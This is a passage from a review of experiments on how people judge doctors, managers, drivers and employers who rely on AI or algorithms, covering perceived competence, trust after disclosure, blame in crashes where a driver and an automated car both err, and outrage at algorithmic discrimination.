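For a doctor who doesn't use the program, the probability of being excellent is about 64%. If excellent doctors were keener to use it, using it would instead suggest that a doctor was excellent. If the hospital required everyone to use it, observers could infer nothing about a doctor's skill from its use, and the probability would stay at 50%. This may be why working with a system did not detectably reduce trust in the employee in the shortlist experiments, where participants could have seen the arrangement as company policy.

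However, a lower opinion of the doctor does not justify less trust in the diagnosis. Suppose the program raises an excellent doctor's accuracy from 90% to 94% and an ordinary doctor's from 75% to 88%. A patient should then expect 90% accuracy from a doctor who uses the program and about 84.5% from one who doesn't. The patient would be right to think the doctor who uses the program is probably less able, and also right to prefer that doctor's diagnosis. If people trust the diagnosis less because they think less of the doctor, they are overlooking what the program adds.

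### Doctors who consult a computer

*Patients derogate physicians who use a computer-assisted diagnostic aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports two experiments in which students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or deep-vein blood clot. The doctor in the story used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or an aid from a prestigious medical centre. Participants thought the doctors who used no aid were more capable, according to Healthcare Economist's *Physicians who use DSS lose prestige in their patients eyes* (2008). *Diagnostic aids and overall physician ratings* (Karnopp, Morrison and Shaffer, 2008) reports that doctors with an aid also received lower ratings for professionalism and overall satisfaction.

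Patients' dissatisfaction with doctors who use a computer for help seems to come from the computer itself. Karnopp and colleagues describe a follow-up by the same group in which doctors who asked a human expert for help received higher ratings of diagnostic ability than those who used a computer. If patients simply saw needing help as weakness, they should have rated both groups equally low. They may see consulting a colleague as normal, careful medicine and consulting a computer as a substitute for thinking.

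*Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) describes three further experiments on this question. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, participants again considered doctors who used a computer aid less capable, but were also less likely to hold them responsible for a bad outcome.

Other research suggests that people accept medical AI more readily when a doctor makes the decision. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* that people resist care from an AI because they think it will overlook what is unique about them. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. The concern disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision, as buffering predicts.

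The two lines of research appear to conflict because they concern different judgements. Arkes and colleagues asked what people think of the doctor, while Longoni and colleagues studied whether people object to the care. A patient can be glad that a doctor is checking the AI's advice and still suspect that a better doctor wouldn't need that advice.

In a 2020 reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni and colleagues explain that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, but that other considerations can outweigh this resistance. A patient might therefore choose a doctor with an AI over a doctor alone if the pair were known to be clearly more accurate.

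### Labels on advice and in advertisements

In experiments by Reis and colleagues, people rated medical answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the answers were credited to a doctor and an AI together than when they were credited to a doctor alone. In the first study, with 350 people in each group, perceived empathy was 0.26 standard deviations lower when the label named both a doctor and an AI, and 0.27 lower when it named only an AI.

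Participants found the answers equally easy to understand whatever the label, so they did not mark down everything connected with AI. The lower empathy ratings are consistent with the idea that people see less personal effort in AI-assisted work. But participants rated the answers, not the doctor, so the result doesn't show whether they thought less of the doctor.

In another experiment, labelling answers as the work of a doctor assisted by AI also did not significantly increase trust, although participants trusted answers more if they believed a doctor had written them. Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, quotes these results from a paper by Shekar and colleagues.

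Labels naming the source of advice may matter less than the advice itself. In an experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from an AI, but credibility depended more on whether the advice seemed intuitive.

The clearest evidence of how people judge the doctors themselves comes from *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2025, American adults saw fictional advertisements for family doctors. One group's advertisements didn't mention AI, while the other three groups saw advertisements saying that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

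| AI use in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI significantly lowered every rating, by 0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations. The ratings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of AI use.

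Doubts about skill can't explain the whole penalty. Letting software handle appointments reveals nothing about a doctor's ability to diagnose an illness, yet administrative AI lowered perceived trustworthiness by 0.26 standard deviations and empathy by 0.28, while competence fell by only 0.16. When the AI helped with treatment, perceived competence fell by 0.30, about as much as trustworthiness (0.32) and empathy (0.34). Patients may therefore dislike AI for other reasons, such as less time with the doctor or worries about data, and also begin to doubt the doctor's skill when the AI does medical work.

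The control advertisement mentioned no equipment, so part of the penalty may reflect some people's distrust of doctors who advertise technology of any kind. Adding an advertisement for a doctor with a new ultrasound scanner would show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

### Disclosing AI use at work

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including professors, analysts, supervisors and investment funds. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the researchers' summary, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

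University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. People with a favourable view of technology also lost trust, but less than others did.

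The grading experiment also included a professor who had help from a teaching assistant. According to Glessmer, students trusted the professor who used AI less than the one who used an assistant. Doctors who consulted a specialist were likewise judged less harshly than those who relied on a machine.

Describing the AI as merely a tool did not solve the problem. This weakens the tool explanation, although it may still hold for systems that have become an ordinary part of a job.

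Concealing AI use is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that trust in a person fell most when someone else exposed their AI use. An employer who presents a shortlist as a recruiter's own work may therefore avoid losing trust only until an applicant finds out about the software.

### Lazy, unusual or insincere

Schilke and Reimann (2026) examined why disclosure lowers trust, using a case very close to the shortlist experiments. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources saying that she has started using ChatGPT to screen applicants and shortlist candidates. Of the 130, 76 (58%) had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate.

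Some of the 76 objectors said that using AI in this way was not yet common practice. Others thought the manager was being lazy, ignoring candidates or "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". Some considered the process insincere because nobody would see the real person behind an application. The complaints about laziness support the effort premise more directly than any rating of a doctor's competence.

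These answers show what objectors think better than they show how common each complaint is. The researchers defined three kinds of appropriateness, mentioning doing a job properly in one of the definitions, and asked how the manager might violate each kind. People with no concerns did not answer the follow-up questions, so any who admired the manager's efficiency had no chance to say so.

In a later experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse whose managing director had dismissed a colleague. Half learned that the director had drafted the dismissal notice with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a difference of 0.43 points or 0.46 standard deviations. The sample was small, and the rough 95% interval for the difference is 0.04 to 0.82 points.

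The disclosure also made the director seem less committed to his job, less authentic and less typical of someone in his position. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice the behaviour is unusual and then question the person's effort and sincerity. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. However, Schilke and Reimann measured these impressions but didn't vary them separately, so the experiment can't establish that order.

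A dismissal notice is also a special case. An employee may want a manager to write it personally, out of respect, but not mind if the manager uses AI to screen CVs. The experiment therefore shows that using AI can make someone seem less committed, but it may overstate how much this matters for decision support.

### A person with AI compared with AI alone

Most disclosure research compares a person who uses AI with a person who doesn't. For research on hybrids, comparing a person who uses AI with an AI working alone is just as important. If people trust the person with AI less than the AI alone, adding a human to the system reduces trust in it, as the strongest form of the error-compounding account predicts.

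In a passage Glessmer quotes, *The Transparency Dilemma* claims that a person who discloses relying on a machine is "trusted even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task". It attributes the difference to role ambiguity, since others can't tell which part of the work the person did. Merz and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the low fairness of their hybrid.

The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, that the disclosure penalty goes "above and beyond algorithm aversion", people's general distrust of algorithms. Suppose people rate their trust in a professor who grades alone as 5 and in an AI that grades alone as 3. A rating of 3.5 for a professor who uses the AI would support the weaker claim because it is below 4, the average of the two, but people would still trust the professor more than the AI. The stronger claim requires a rating below 3.

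The passage that Glessmer quotes gives no figures and contrasts two concepts, so it may be the paper's argument rather than a measured result. The passage also conflicts with most direct comparisons of trust, in which people trusted the hybrid more than the automated system or about as much. The disclosure research is good evidence that using AI lowers trust in a person, but much weaker evidence that people would trust the AI more without that person.

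### Blame when a driver and a car both make a mistake

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry after neither the driver nor the system braked, and the driver died. Rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people generally blame the human in such cases.

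Researchers asked Americans to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would have missed. In others, both made mistakes, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the second driver by failing to swerve.

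When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by about 64 points on a 100-point scale in the first study. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made little difference. When both made a mistake, participants blamed humans more than machines in all five studies.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
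| 2: Human and machine share control | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: Choice between killing one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: Similar article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference was statistically significant every time, but its size varied greatly. In the nationally representative sample it was only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3. Awad and colleagues emphasise that the direction was the same in 33 of 40 demographic groups. Even so, the difference in the best sample is too small to support the claim that the public blames drivers and excuses cars.

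Sharing control with a human also reduced blame for the machine. In the second study, the machine's failure was fatal in every case. Participants' blame for the machine was 75.6 when the car was fully automated, 59.5 when a human monitored the machine, and 48.5 when the machine monitored a human.

Estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), imply that the humans in the second study received blame scores of about 70 when they monitored the machine and 73 when they drove. Adding the machine's scores gives totals of about 130 and 121.

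Adding a second driver considerably increased the total blame, although the machine received less than it did alone. People were therefore not dividing a fixed amount of blame. If they had split the 75.6 points for a lone machine equally, each driver would have received about 38. The actual increase is somewhat smaller than these totals suggest, because participants also put some blame on the passenger of a fully automated car.

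People hold a doctor less responsible when the doctor uses an aid, but they blame a driver more than an automated car. These findings are compatible because the first compares a person with and without a machine, while the second compares a person with a machine. For example, a doctor might receive 80 points of blame when working alone and 70 when working with an aid that receives 55. The aid would have reduced the doctor's blame, but the doctor would still receive more blame than the aid.

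Participants in the first two studies rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so higher expectations of human skill do not explain why people blamed the human more. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may find a voluntary action a more satisfying explanation for harm than a physical cause, and may be unsure whether a machine counts as an agent.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

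People also react less strongly to a machine's bias than to a person's. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a technology company that hired almost no women. Either an algorithm or an HR specialist gave each applicant a star rating, systematically rating women lower, and a committee of executives then chose from the highest rated.

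Among 770 participants, outrage at the discrimination was lower when the algorithm had rated the applicants (an average of 61.1 out of 100) than when the specialist had (73.4), a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist (59.4 compared with 74.7), which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 had not shown a significant difference, but the researchers preregistered the larger sample, and the result remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

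The committee made the final choice in both versions, so the experiment compares a hybrid process with an entirely human one. In five other experiments, the algorithm or the specialist made the hiring decision alone, and outrage was again lower for the algorithm, by 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. This difference therefore seems to depend little on whether humans make the final choice, although the two sets of experiments measured outrage differently.

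The lack of outrage did not clearly benefit the company. In another experiment, 458 people reported how outraged they were at the company before and after learning of the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After | 64.5 | 60.2 |

The discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible than when a specialist was, but people had already objected more to the company for using an algorithm, and the final difference in outrage was not significant. The same participants rated the acceptability of having the algorithm screen applicants at 57.4, compared with 73.4 for the specialist. Leniency towards a machine's bias is therefore not a sign of trust, because people may still not want the machine to do the job.

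The result may also depend on how people picture the algorithm. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (2022), a poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, reports the opposite finding. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than humans who discriminated in the same way. If perceived prejudice drives outrage, these participants should have been angrier at the algorithm than at the human.

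### How blame could affect trust in the pair

A joint error can damage trust in the person, the system or both. Suppose, for illustration, that either one loses one point of trust for full blame and half a point for half the blame. Suppose also that people give the human four-fifths of the weight when they judge the pair, which is one possibility that fits the shortlist experiments.

| Pattern of blame | Human's loss | System's loss | Pair's loss |
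|---|---|---|---|
| Blame adds up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each takes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All falls on the human | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If people split the blame for an error between the human and the machine, the pair loses less trust than a single adviser would. If they blame each in full, the pair loses as much trust as a single adviser, and more if they also conclude that the checking has failed. If they blame only the human, the pair still loses almost as much trust as when they blame both in full, because trust in the pair depends mainly on the human. Blaming only the human would protect the pair much better if trust depended mainly on the machine.

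The crash experiments fall between the first and third patterns, since participants blamed both drivers heavily and the human somewhat more. Similarly, Waldman and Martin found that errors reduced the legitimacy of human officials more than that of a computer program. But blame concerns a past act and trust depends on what people expect next, so a person might blame an inattentive driver and still resolve never to use that car's autopilot.

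The 2018 version of the crash paper offers weak evidence that people judge blame and competence differently. Participants in the first study rated the drivers' competence before reading about a crash, and those in the second study did so afterwards. The later ratings were lower by about the same amount for humans and machines, even though people blamed the humans more. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that a joint error may reduce confidence in the human and the machine equally.

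Who people blame for an error can affect what gets fixed afterward. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will excuse manufacturers when a driver was also at fault, leaving manufacturers less reason to fix their cars. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. An employer could then keep the software that produced a biased shortlist and replace only the recruiter who approved it.
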